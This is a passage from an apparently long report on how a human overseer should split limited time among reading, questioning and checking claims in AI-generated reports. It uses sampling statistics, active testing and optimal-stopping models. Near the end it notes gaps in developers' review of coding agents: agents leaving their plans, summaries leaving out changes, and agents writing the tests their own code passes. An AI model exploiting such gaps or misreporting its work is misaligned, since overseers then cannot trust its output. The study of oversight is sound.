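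For a classifier trained on only 250 images, choosing test images by its own uncertainty gave worse estimates of its performance than choosing at random. Using a random forest, a simpler model that needs less compute, to choose the images gave the best estimates. It helped because it made different mistakes from the classifier, and it did not have to be more accurate. So an overseer should ask a different assistant, preferably one from another developer, which claims look doubtful. This will still miss some errors, because both assistants will be confident in some of the same false claims.

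### Cheap checks and expensive ones

The overseer may also be able to choose between checkers. Suppose a claim has an expected harm (the chance that it is false times the harm if it is) of $1,000. An automatic citation checker that takes one minute of the overseer's time and catches 60% of errors would avoid $600 of that harm. A specialist who takes 12 minutes and catches 90% of the remaining errors would avoid another $360, or $30 a minute. It makes sense to run the automatic check on nearly everything and send the specialist only the claims with the most expected harm left. If the specialist tends to miss the same errors as the automatic checker, the second check avoids less than $30 of harm a minute.

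*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies a similar choice between a cheap, less accurate rater and an expensive, more accurate one, both of which may be AI systems. The goal is to estimate an average rating, and a rule decides for each item whether to pay for the expensive rater. The benefit depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are, how unevenly they fall across items, and how much the expensive rater's ratings vary. If the cheap rater is equally unreliable on every item, it doesn't matter which items go to the expensive rater.

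### Finding errors and measuring them

If the ranking works well, the claims checked first will have a higher error rate than the full set. For the same reason, auditors are not allowed to extrapolate from targeted checks to all items. The PCAOB lets them combine targeted selection with sampling, and an overseer can do the same.

An overseer can be more likely to check some claims than others, as long as they know each claim's chance of being checked and none of those chances is zero. Suppose a system has produced 100 claims, of which 20 look suspicious. The overseer checks 10 of the suspicious claims and 8 of the other 80, choosing at random within each group, and finds four false claims among the suspicious ones and one among the others.

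| Group | Claims | Checked | Chance of selection | Found false | Weight | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Other | 80 | 8 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Five of the 18 checked claims (28%) are false, but the overseer checked half of the suspicious claims and only a tenth of the others. Weighting each false claim by one divided by its chance of selection, so that a suspicious one counts as two and any other as ten, gives an estimate of 18 false claims in 100.

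This estimate is unbiased even if the suspicions are worthless, which means that it would average out to the true number if the overseer repeated the selection many times. A single estimate can still be far off. If the overseer had found no errors among the eight ordinary claims, the estimate would have been 8%, and with two errors it would have been 28%. Weighting cannot help an overseer who checks only the top five claims on a list, because the rest had no chance of selection.

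### Getting the same precision from fewer labels

Kossen and colleagues use weighting to test AI models. Their method, active testing, picks items one at a time and favours those on which the model will probably do badly. A separate model, called a surrogate, predicts which items those are. When the tester has picked an item and obtained its correct label, the model's error on it gets the weight

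1 + (*N* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *m*) × (1 ÷ ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1).

Here *N* is the number of items, *M* is the number of labels the tester can collect, *m* is the item's place in the sequence and *q* is its chance of selection at that step. An item's weight is 1 if all the remaining items had the same chance of selection. If the item had twice that chance, its weight is about one half, provided *M* is small compared with *N*. On two sets of images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection, and on a harder set it needed about half as many.

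In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) typically cut the error of the estimate by 25–50% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size. In one case, using sentences from film reviews, a larger surrogate did poorly because many of the reference labels were wrong. Of the 45 sentences on which the tested model seemed to do worst, 75% were mislabelled. Overseers who target well will also keep finding cases where the evidence is wrong and the system is right, which is another reason to recheck flagged claims. These tests used classification and multiple-choice questions, but *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks in which the model generates its answer, which are closer to report writing.

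Another way to save labels is to let an AI checker judge every claim and use human checks to correct its average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

estimate = average prediction for all items − (average prediction − average true value) for the checked items.

Suppose an AI checker calls 8% of 10,000 claims false. The overseer checks 200 of them at random and finds that 10% are false, whereas the AI checker had called only 7% of those 200 false. The AI checker's rate is three points too low, so the corrected estimate is 11%. The 95% margin of error is

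1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − true value) ÷ number checked + variance of predictions ÷ number of items).

If the AI checker was wrong about 10 of the 200 claims, the margin is 3.1 points. The 200 human checks alone would give a margin of 4.2 points. Without the AI checker, the overseer would need about 356 human checks to match the combined method's margin.

When errors are rare, an AI checker has to be very accurate to help. If 10% of claims are false, a checker that is wrong about much more than 9% of claims gives a wider margin of error than using no checker. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the checker's predictions according to how good they turn out to be.

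*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines predictions with targeted selection. Ideally, an item's chance of selection is proportional to the expected size of its prediction error. The estimate starts from the predictions for all items. For each selected item, it then adds the true value minus the prediction, divided by that item's chance of selection. The table shows how many fewer labels this method needed for the same precision.

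| Quantity estimated | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | Over 75% | 20–25% |

For Biden's approval, most of the reduction in labels came from the predictions. Adding targeting required a quarter fewer labels than using predictions with random selection. If the two together reduced every 100 labels in an ordinary random sample to 15, predictions alone would have reduced them to about 20.

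The savings also depended on good predictions. The two approval estimates, for example, used a model trained on half of the survey data. When Zrnic and Candès trained the model on only ten answers and never updated it, targeted selection could do worse than random selection. When they updated the model after every 100 new answers, targeted selection again did better, with savings of roughly 30–35% over random selection that also used predictions. An overseer who has just started using a system also has little to base predictions on, so targeting may not save much at first.

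### Learning which tasks need checking

Ye and colleagues, whose method divides human labels among many AI tasks, model each task with an importance *w*, a cost per human label *c* and a difficulty *A*. The difficulty is the variance that remains in the human labels after making the best use of the AI predictions. With *n* labels, the expected squared error of a task's estimate is *A* ÷ *n*, assuming that AI predictions are plentiful. The aim is to minimise the sum of *w* × *A* ÷ *n* over all tasks within a fixed budget. If the difficulties were known, the best number of labels for each task would be proportional to

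√(*w* × *A* ÷ *c*).

If importance and cost are equal, a task that is four times as difficult as another should get twice as many labels. The number of labels grows with the square root of difficulty because each extra label on the same task improves its estimate less than the one before. An overseer looking for errors doesn't have this reason to spread out the checks and can take the highest-ranked claims in order.

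The difficulties are not known in advance, so the method learns them as it goes:

1. It collects a few labels for every task (three in the experiments) and estimates each difficulty.
2. It gives the next label to the task with the highest *w* × *A* ÷ (*c* × *n*²), which is roughly how much one more label would reduce the total error per dollar.
3. It uses the new label to update that task's difficulty and the weight on its AI predictions, and then returns to step 2.

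If two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1 and ten labels each, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so the harder task gets the next label. A task can look easy because its first three labels happened to agree. To avoid neglecting such a task, the method uses a deliberately high estimate of *A* in the score, adding a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. This estimate is called an upper confidence bound, the "UCB" in the method's name, TRD-UCB (TRD stands for "tuned rectification difficulty").

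Ye and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the extra error from not knowing the difficulties shrinks almost as fast as one over the budget squared, while the smallest achievable error shrinks only as one over the budget. Their proof covers a version with a more cautious margin than the one they used in their experiments.

In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, the method's expected error was 3.4% above that of the ideal allocation, while an equal split's was 36.4% above. The method's actual error was 24.3% lower than an equal split's when task difficulty varied most, but only 2.7% lower when it varied least.

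The survey test used 68 multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1-mini's predictions of how each respondent would answer. For 21 of the questions, the model predicted the same answer for everybody, so its predictions didn't help. With 2,000 labels, the method's error was 2.7% lower than an equal split's. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split did better, mainly because some yes-or-no questions looked easy when the early answers were nearly unanimous, and the method stopped collecting labels for them too soon. In constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty varied together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than an equal split's.

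The method is therefore of little use to an overseer who can check only six claims in a report. It could help a company that checks thousands of claims a month and wants to know how often its system gets dates, figures and citations wrong, especially if some of those errors matter much more than others.

### How many checks to leave to chance

Targeting can do worse than random selection when the overseer is wrong about where the errors are. An item that the model wrongly treats as certain has almost no chance of selection, and if it does come up, its enormous weight distorts the estimate. Kossen and colleagues guard against this by giving every item a minimum chance. Zrnic and Candès mix the two kinds of selection:

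chance of selection = (1 − *τ*) × targeted chance + *τ* × equal chance.

They set *τ* using past data when they have it. When labels arrive one at a time, they default to 0.5, which leaves half of the selection to chance.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, mix random and targeted selection according to how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. They tested this on three text-labelling tasks, including spotting misinformation in headlines, where GPT-4o had stated its confidence in each label. Targeting by stated confidence alone often gave very imprecise estimates, because the model was overconfident. The mixture was essentially never worse than either random or fully targeted selection. On survey and census data, the best mixture shifted towards targeted selection as the estimates of the model's errors improved.

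Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, reduce the effect of noise in the uncertainty scores by learning a smoother selection rule from them. The method in Wu (2026), *Pro-Active Inference*, chooses each item from all those remaining. It beat an earlier adaptive method in the vast majority of tests on eight datasets, but comparisons with simpler methods, including random selection, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes makes results worse.

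All of these methods are designed for precise estimates, so their mixtures are only a rough guide for an overseer who mainly wants to find errors. Such an overseer can use random checks to see what the ranking misses. Suppose the overseer reviews 60 reports of 40 claims each and has time for six checks per report. The overseer checks the five highest-ranked claims in each report and one chosen at random from the other 35.

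| Selection | Claims | Checked | Found false | Share false | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 300 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 60 |
| Random | 2,100 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 105 |

The ranking works, because false claims are four times as common among the claims it selects as among the others. But the random checks found three errors among the other claims, and each check represents 35 claims, so those claims probably contain about 105 errors. With so few errors found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290. Even so, the overseer has learned from the random checks that the other claims may well contain more errors than the 60 the targeted checks found.

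If the sixth-ranked claim in each report is false as often as the top five, a sixth targeted check in place of the random one would have found about 12 errors over the 60 reports instead of three. The overseer would therefore miss about nine errors in order to learn how many remain. The three errors the random checks found can also improve the ranking. If all of them come from outdated sources, for example, the overseer can start treating claims with old sources as more likely to be false.

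When the system is new and the ranking is untested, choosing about half of the checks at random is a reasonable start. That share can fall once the targeted checks clearly find more errors than the random ones. It should rise again after the system changes, and it should never fall to zero. Ye and colleagues tried a version of their method that chose tasks at random less and less often. In the survey test, its expected error stayed about 3.5% above the ideal from 2,000 labels onwards, because it rarely went back to questions whose difficulty it had underestimated.

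An overseer with a single report and no plans to use the system again has much less reason to check at random. One random check among 35 claims has less than a 3% chance of hitting any particular error, and the overseer will have no later reports on which to use what it shows about the ranking. Over many reports, random checks are also useful because a system cannot predict them.

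## How should a fixed budget be divided among the three?

An overseer should give the next minute to whichever activity would most improve the decision. If ten more minutes of verifying would prevent more harm than the last ten minutes of reading, the overseer should read less and verify more. The division is right when moving time from one activity to another would no longer improve the decision.

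The rule comes from research on how a reasoner should ration its thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes Russell and Wefald's version, in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. The reasoner should act once no further computation has a positive value. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same test to gathering evidence and verifying results, as well as to reasoning, in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces.

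The rule is hard to apply because the value of a minute depends on how the overseer spends the others.

### Why the three cannot be ranked separately

Some pieces of information are useful only in combination. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which two signals are each worthless alone but valuable together. An overseer checking whether a report copied a debt figure correctly needs both the figure in the report and the figure in the source, since neither is enough alone.

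*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that if no result from one source could change the decision by itself, consulting that source never lowers the value of a second source and may raise it.

Their worked example has three possible situations and three actions. An equivalent case is a report in which the revenue figures may be wrong, the debt figures may be wrong, or both may be right. The overseer can send the report back for new revenue figures or new debt figures, or accept it, and earns up to 12 points depending on the choice. One source gives a hint about revenue and another about debt, and each hint is right 75% of the time.

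| Chance that revenue is wrong / debt is wrong / neither | Value of the revenue hint alone | Value of the debt hint alone | Value of the debt hint after the revenue hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% / 18% / 73% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 25% / 17% / 58% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 42% / 42% / 17% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the revenue hint has no value on its own but raises the value of the debt hint by a quarter, because it usually makes a revenue error less likely and leaves the overseer with the question that the debt hint can answer. In the last row, both hints help with the same choice between two corrections, so the second adds little to the first. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that two sources can also overlap in some respects and complement each other in others.

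Reading and questioning mostly work like the revenue hint in the first row. They seldom settle whether a claim is true, but they help the overseer choose which claims to check. Ranking the three activities by what each achieves alone would therefore undervalue both. But further checks are worthless when reading alone settles the matter, as when it reveals a contradiction in a report that the overseer must reject for any error.

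### Looking more than one step ahead

An overseer has to compare whole plans, such as "read everything, then check six claims", because choosing the most productive use of each minute separately would mean never starting to read. In the 40-claim example, a random check has a 5% chance of finding a false claim straight away, while reading one claim finds nothing until a check follows.

Repeated checks can raise the same problem. The investor in the earlier example, with $10,000 to gain and $40,000 to lose, should act only if a claim is more than 80% likely to be true. Suppose the investor now puts the chance at 90%. A specialist who is right 65% of the time calls the claim false, which lowers the chance to 83%. The investor would act whatever the specialist said, so one opinion is worth nothing. If a second specialist independently agrees with the first, the chance falls to 72% and the investor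 holds back. Together, the two opinions are worth about $590.

*MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), a paper on search algorithms, reports that methods which estimate the value of one sample at a time stop too early for this reason. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) offers a quick test, which is to compare the value per experiment of running one experiment and of running two. If the value per experiment is higher for two, the value of a single experiment is a poor guide.

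The same effect can make concentrating effort better than spreading it. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, studied how to find the best of several options with a limited number of measurements. When many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them completely. An overseer choosing among ten similar AI-written proposals might learn more by testing four properly than by glancing at all ten.

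Economists disagree about how general the problem is. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024) replies in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that this depends on how one measures the amount, and that under a natural measure each extra unit is worth less than the one before. But an overseer has to divide up minutes rather than units of information, and the first few minutes on a hard claim may yield very little.

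### How far screening can stretch a few checks

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derived a limit on how much a cheap look at many records can add to a few careful checks. The overseer screens *K* records, which gives each a rough score, and uses the scores to choose *B* of them to verify. Some records are informative, meaning that verifying them reduces uncertainty about the question at hand. Verifying any other record yields nothing. The total gain in information is at most

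*B* × *I*<sub>ver</sub> × (*p* + √((ln 2 ÷ 2) × *J* × *K* ÷ *B*)).

- *p* is the share of records that are informative.
- *I*<sub>ver</sub> is the information, in bits, from verifying one informative record.
- *J* is the information, also in bits, that a record's score gives about whether the record is informative. It is zero if the scores are pure noise.

The part in brackets is an upper limit on the hit rate, the share of verified records that are informative. Random checks have a hit rate of *p*, and screening can add at most the square root term.

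The proof has four steps:

1. The overseer chooses records by their scores, so the choice cannot contain more information about which records are informative than the scores do. That is at most *J* bits per record.
2. The overseer verifies only a fraction *B* ÷ *K* of the records. Even if all the information from screening concerns that fraction, the verified records can differ from the whole pool by at most *J* × *K* ÷ *B* bits.
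3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns this difference in bits into a maximum difference in hit rate, which is the square root in the formula.
4. Each informative record adds at most *I*<sub>ver</sub> bits, so multiplying the hit rate by *B* × *I*<sub>ver</sub> gives the limit.

The ceiling on the hit rate holds for any yes-or-no property, so an overseer looking for errors can let *p* be the share of claims that are false rather than informative. Suppose 5% of 40 claims are false, and the overseer flags eight after reading, including 60% of the false ones on average. The flags then provide about 0.03 bits of information per claim. With six checks, the formula allows a hit rate of up to 31%, but only 15% of the flagged claims are false, so the limit can be about twice what an overseer achieves.

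You also proves that the gain from screening can grow in proportion to √(*J* × *K* × *B*), as the limit suggests, if the overseer verifies the records with the highest scores. The proof applies only when the scores are very weak, there are a very large number of records with separate claims, and the overseer verifies a fixed fraction of them. For stronger scores, the expected number of hits is exactly the sum of the *B* highest probabilities that screening assigns. In simulations with 10,000 records, about 1% of them informative, the gains closely matched this formula at four strengths of screening.

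When *K* is much larger than *B*, the benefit of screening more records depends on how often a record scores far above the rest. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the verified records score when the overseer verifies only the highest-scoring ones. When scores predict hits only weakly, the hit rate improves in proportion to this number. The table covers a bell curve and one heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution with exponent 4).

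| Records screened per check | Bell-shaped scores | Heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 13.1 |

Screening a hundred times as many records less than doubles the benefit if scores follow a bell curve, but multiplies it by six if scores are heavy-tailed, because a larger pool keeps producing records far more promising than any before. One practical test is to double the pool. If the best few candidates barely improve, more screening is unlikely to help much.

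In a single report, the first thing an overseer runs out of is claims to screen. After reading all 40, the overseer can only screen them better, by rereading or asking questions. The limit also counts bits regardless of their consequences, so a bit about a founding date counts as much as a bit about a valuation.

### How much time screening deserves

*You* limits how many records are screened and how many are verified, but it does not make screening and verification share a time budget. Adding a shared budget gives a rough guide to dividing the time. The guide is calculated from an upper limit, and nobody has proved that the resulting division is optimal.

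Suppose that screening a record takes *s* minutes, verifying one takes *v* minutes, and the overseer has *T* minutes, so that *s* × *K* + *v* × *B* = *T*. The screening part of the limit depends on the product *K* × *B*. That product is largest when *s* × *K* and *v* × *B* are equal, so the overseer would spend half the time on screening and half on verifying, however much longer a check takes. The other part of the limit, *B* × *p*, grows only with the number of checks and pulls time towards verifying. Taking both parts together, the limit is highest when the share of time for screening is

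½ × (1 − *p* ÷ √(*p*² + *A*²)), where *A* = √((ln 2 ÷ 2) × *J* × *v* ÷ *s*).

The next table applies this to half-minute readings and six-minute checks.

| Share of claims that are false | Information per claim from screening | Share of time for screening |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 bits | 43% |
| 5% | 0.001 bits | 19% |
| 30% | 0.03 bits | 18% |
| 30% | 0.001 bits | 1% |

Screening should get the most time when errors are rare and screening detects them well. In the first row, its share is 43% of an hour, or 26 minutes, which is enough to read 51 claims. A report of 40 claims takes 20 minutes to read, so the overseer should read all of it and spend the remaining 40 minutes on questioning and verifying.

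These shares are probably too high for most real screens. With weak, bell-shaped scores, the best share for screening is about a third even if the overseer ignores the *B* × *p* part, because the benefit of a larger pool grows more slowly than the limit allows. But the formula treats the quality of the scores as fixed, and slower reading may improve it.

A proven optimum does exist for a different aim. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* gives one for estimating an average rating when the expensive rater sees a random share of the items. The best share is

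√((cheap cost ÷ expensive cost) × *E* ÷ (*V* − *E*)),

where *E* is the average squared error of the cheap ratings and *V* is the variance of the expensive ones. Suppose 10% of claims are false, a quick verdict takes half a minute and a check takes six. If the quick verdicts are wrong on 5% of claims, the overseer should check 32% of them. If they are wrong on 1%, checking 10% is enough. If they are wrong on more than about 8%, the quick verdicts are not worth having, and the overseer should check every claim in a smaller sample.

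### Solving the 40-claim example

As before, the overseer has 60 minutes for 40 claims, two of which are false. Each claim takes half a minute to read, two minutes to ask about and six minutes to check. We assume that checks always give the right answer and that, after reading all 40 claims, the overseer flags eight as doubtful. We also assume that each false claim has a 60% chance of being flagged, independently of the other.

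| Plan | Minutes used | Chance of catching at least one false claim | False claims caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check ten claims at random | 60 | 44% | 0.5 |
| Read half the claims, check the four flagged and four unread ones | 58 | 64% | 0.8 |
| Read everything, check six of the eight flagged claims | 56 | 71% | 0.9 |

The 71% comes from two cases. There is a 48% chance that exactly one of the two false claims is among the eight flagged, and six checks then reach it 75% of the time. There is a 36% chance that both false claims are among the eight, and six checks then reach at least one of them 27 times out of 28. The total is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 27/28, or about 0.71.

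Reading first beats ten random checks if the reader flags each false claim with a probability of just over one third. Someone flagging eight claims at random would flag each false claim 20% of the time, so the reader has to do clearly better than chance but doesn't need to be good. Reviewers in the code experiment by Fregnan and colleagues found planted bugs 36–61% of the time, which would be enough. Some errors are harder to spot, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reading an AI agent's log missed small errors with large effects.

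The overseer could also read twice as fast, which takes ten minutes and leaves time to check all eight flagged claims. This catches more false claims than careful reading if the faster reading still flags at least 45% of them, compared with 60% for careful reading. The code-inspection figures that Panko collected don't settle whether it would. Tripling the reading speed cut the errors found per 100 lines by 25% in one set of figures and by 59% in another.

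One way questions can help is by showing the overseer which flagged claims to check. Asking about all eight takes 16 minutes and reduces the number of checks from six to four. Six checks cover any given flagged claim 75% of the time, while four cover it 50% of the time if the answers are useless. Asking about all eight is therefore worthwhile only if the answers raise the chance of checking a flagged false claim from 50% to more than 75%. However, the plan with six checks leaves four minutes over, so the overseer can ask two questions without giving up a check.

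The other way is to make checks shorter. If asking for the exact passage behind each flagged claim halves the time per check, as supposed earlier, the overseer can check all eight claims in the remaining 40 minutes. The chance of catching at least one false claim rises to 84%, and the average number caught rises to 1.2. In this example, asking for the passages is more useful than asking which claims to doubt, provided the passages are not misleading out of context.

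If checks caught only 80% of the false claims they were applied to, the average number caught would fall by a fifth under every plan, so the plans' ranking would not change. The ranking could change if the errors that overseers flag when reading are also the hardest to catch by checking.

### When to stop

An overseer who can put a value on time should stop when no remaining activity is worth the time it takes. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the best-known exact rule for this kind of decision. In its model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize.

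Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the guaranteed prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a simplified version of Weitzman's example. Box A costs 15 to open and contains either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and has a 20% chance of containing 240; otherwise it is empty. Box A is cheaper and has the higher average prize, but its reservation price is 70 and B's is 140. Opening B first brings an average profit of 78, compared with 75 for opening A first. If Pandora opens B first and finds the 240, she can stop and save the fee for A, but if she opens A first, she will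 open B whatever she finds.

The rule becomes simpler if one confirmed error is enough to reject a report. Every check that finds an error is then worth the same amount, *R*, and a check that costs *c* and finds an error with probability *p* has a reservation price of *R* − *c* ÷ *p*. The overseer should therefore start with the claim that has the highest chance of revealing an error per minute of checking, and stop at the first error or when *p* × *R* falls below *c*. For example, if a minute costs $2 and rejecting a bad report is worth $200, a six-minute check costs $12 and is worthwhile if its chance of finding an error is above 6%.

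Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The contents of the boxes must be independent, and the searcher must know the odds. The rule can also fail if the searcher may open only some of the boxes or runs out of time. If the searcher could open only one box, box A would bring an average profit of 62.5 and box B 28. The time limit does no harm when all checks take equally long and catching any error is equally valuable, because the overseer can check the claims most likely to be false.

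Claims in one report are seldom independent, so a clean result often suggests the remaining claims are sounder too. Suppose correcting a false claim is worth $100, a check costs $12 and the overseer has eight flagged claims. The overseer thinks it equally likely that 5% or 25% of such claims are false. The first check has a 15% chance of finding an error, so it is worth $15. After three clean checks, the chance falls to 11.6%, so the next check is worth slightly less than it costs. But an error would make the higher rate more likely and the remaining checks more valuable. An overseer who accounts for this should stop only after five clean checks in a row.

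This way of stopping suits an overseer who is looking for errors to correct, but one who wants to certify an error rate with a stated confidence needs a stopping rule fixed in advance.

### A cheap look before an expensive one

In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025), Pandora can pay a small fee for a partial look inside a box before deciding whether to open it fully. This is close to an overseer's choice between asking about a claim and checking it at once. In one example, each of many boxes costs 100 to open and has an even chance of containing 110. Opening them blindly loses money on average, but if an almost free look reveals which boxes contain the prize, Pandora makes a profit of nearly 10.

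Pandora should still stop when her best prize so far is at least as high as every remaining threshold, including those for partial looks. Deciding what to do next is harder, because finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. But she can decide in advance which boxes to open fully straight away and which to take a partial look at first. The best plan of this kind achieves at least 63% of the highest possible profit, and in simulations it came very close to the maximum.

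Aouad and colleagues also solved a special case in which all boxes look the same at first, each contains the prize or nothing, and a partial look shows whether a box is promising. When the partial look is worth considering, the best policy is as follows:

- Open any promising box immediately.
- Take partial looks only while the number of closed boxes is above a certain threshold, and below it open closed boxes directly.
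- Leave unpromising boxes until last, or never open them.

The threshold exists because a searcher with few boxes left will probably open most of them anyway, so a partial look saves little. The overseer in the 40-claim example is in this position after reading. They have time to check six of the eight flagged claims, so a round of questions can spare only a few wasted checks. Questions would be more useful if reading had flagged 20 claims.

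The advice to open promising boxes immediately also applies to reading, but only when one error is enough to reject the report. In that case, an overseer who finds a very suspicious claim on page 2 should check it before reading page 3, because a confirmed error would make it unnecessary to read the rest.

An overseer can also rely on a claim without checking it, whereas Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking its prize. Beyhaghi and Cai report that this option makes the best policy NP-hard to find, but that searchers who decide beforehand which box they might take unopened can get at least 80% of the highest possible value.

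### Stakes, error rates and slow checks

Higher stakes justify a larger budget, which changes the division. Suppose the overseer in the 40-claim example has no time limit but values time at $2 a minute. Reading everything and checking all eight flagged claims takes 68 minutes, costs $136 and catches 1.2 of the two false claims on average. Checking all 40 claims without a separate reading takes four hours, costs $480 and catches both.

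| Harm from each false claim | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Under about $113 | Accept the report without review |
| $113 to $430 | Read everything and check the flagged claims |
| Over $430 | Check every claim |

Reading to choose which claims to check is most useful when the stakes are moderate. If the stakes are low, reading, questioning and verifying are all not worth the time. If they are high, missing the false claims that reading fails to flag would do too much harm.

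*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about allocating a limited resource using a risk model and accurate but expensive checks. The checks are most useful when each costs less than the resource, checking everyone would be too expensive, and there is real uncertainty about cases near the cutoff. Each extra check adds less benefit than the one before, which favours checking the borderline cases over checking every case.

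The error rate matters too. In the next table, the limit is again one hour, and we assume that reading always flags 60% of false claims and 18% of true ones, as in the solved example.

| False claims among the 40 | Caught by ten random checks | Caught by reading, then six checks of flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

When more than about 43% of the claims are false, random checks catch more errors, because almost any claim is worth checking. An overseer who suspects a report is this bad should start with a few checks and, if they fail, reject the report without reading it.

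At the other extreme, where errors are rare, reading helps the overseer choose which claims to check, but the review as a whole may cost more than it is worth. If only one report in ten contained a false claim, the plan with six checks would catch about one error in every 20 reports, at roughly $2,240 per error, compared with $124 when every report contains two false claims. The real difference is probably larger, since people miss a greater share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can therefore cost more as accuracy improves. If errors were so rare that the overseer's chance of flagging a false claim fell below one third, the overseer would do better to skip the reading and check claims at random.

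The time a check takes has the clearest effect on the division.

| Minutes per check | Caught by random checks alone | Caught by reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When a check takes less than two minutes, the overseer should go straight to checking, and at a minute and a half there is time to check every claim. When a check takes longer than two minutes, reading the report first catches more errors. At 25 minutes per check, roughly the time per claim in *DeepFact*, an overseer who has read the report has time for only one check, with 15 minutes left over. That is enough for seven questions, so the overseer can ask about nearly all the flagged claims without giving up the check. Unless the answers are misleading, asking can only improve the choice of which claim to verify.

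If a check takes more than 40 minutes, the overseer does not have time to both read the whole report and complete a check. After reading, the overseer would then spend most of the remaining time on questions, but the answers would not settle any fact outside the report. The overseer should ask for more time or avoid relying on the claims that matter most.

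## How do volume and fatigue change the division?

When work keeps arriving, the more time an overseer spends on one item, the less remains for the next. Suppose the overseer who had an hour for one 40-claim report now receives two such reports an hour. Each report contains two false claims, and reading and checking work as before, so 15% of flagged claims are false.

| Plan for the hour | False claims caught on average, out of four |
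|---|---|
| Read both reports, then check three flagged claims | 0.45 |
| Check five random claims in each report without reading | 0.50 |
| Read half of each report, then check three flagged claims in each | 0.90 |
| Read one report and check six flagged claims, accept the other unread | 0.90 |

Reading everything does worst because the overseer flags about 16 claims and has time to check only three. This plan would match the best ones only if the overseer could pick out three claims with a 30% chance of being false. When volume doubles, the overseer should therefore cut back on reading before checks. Reading one report in full lets the overseer notice contradictions, while reading half of each means that neither goes through unexamined. If one report matters much more than the other, the overseer should spend the whole hour on it.

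### How overseers of AI agents spend their effort

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers did much of their oversight before there was any code to read, by writing standing instructions, barring certain actions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting large tasks into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, for which they used four shortcuts. The interviews did not measure what the shortcuts miss, but some gaps follow from how the shortcuts work.

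| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | Steps where the agent departed from the plan |
| Treating code that passes its tests as correct | Faults that no test covers |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summaries | Small errors, and changes the summary leaves out |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Errors that only a specialist would recognise |

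Running tests is a weak form of verifying if the agent wrote the tests and nobody has read them. Some participants varied their effort with the stakes. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents work freely on prototypes. Each fix added work, because participants felt they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

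Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so developers may divide their effort differently.

Developers also question AI assistants during review, but more often to understand code than to decide what to look at. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, while 25% used it to prioritise among changes and 13% among pull requests.

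### What happens to review when output doubles

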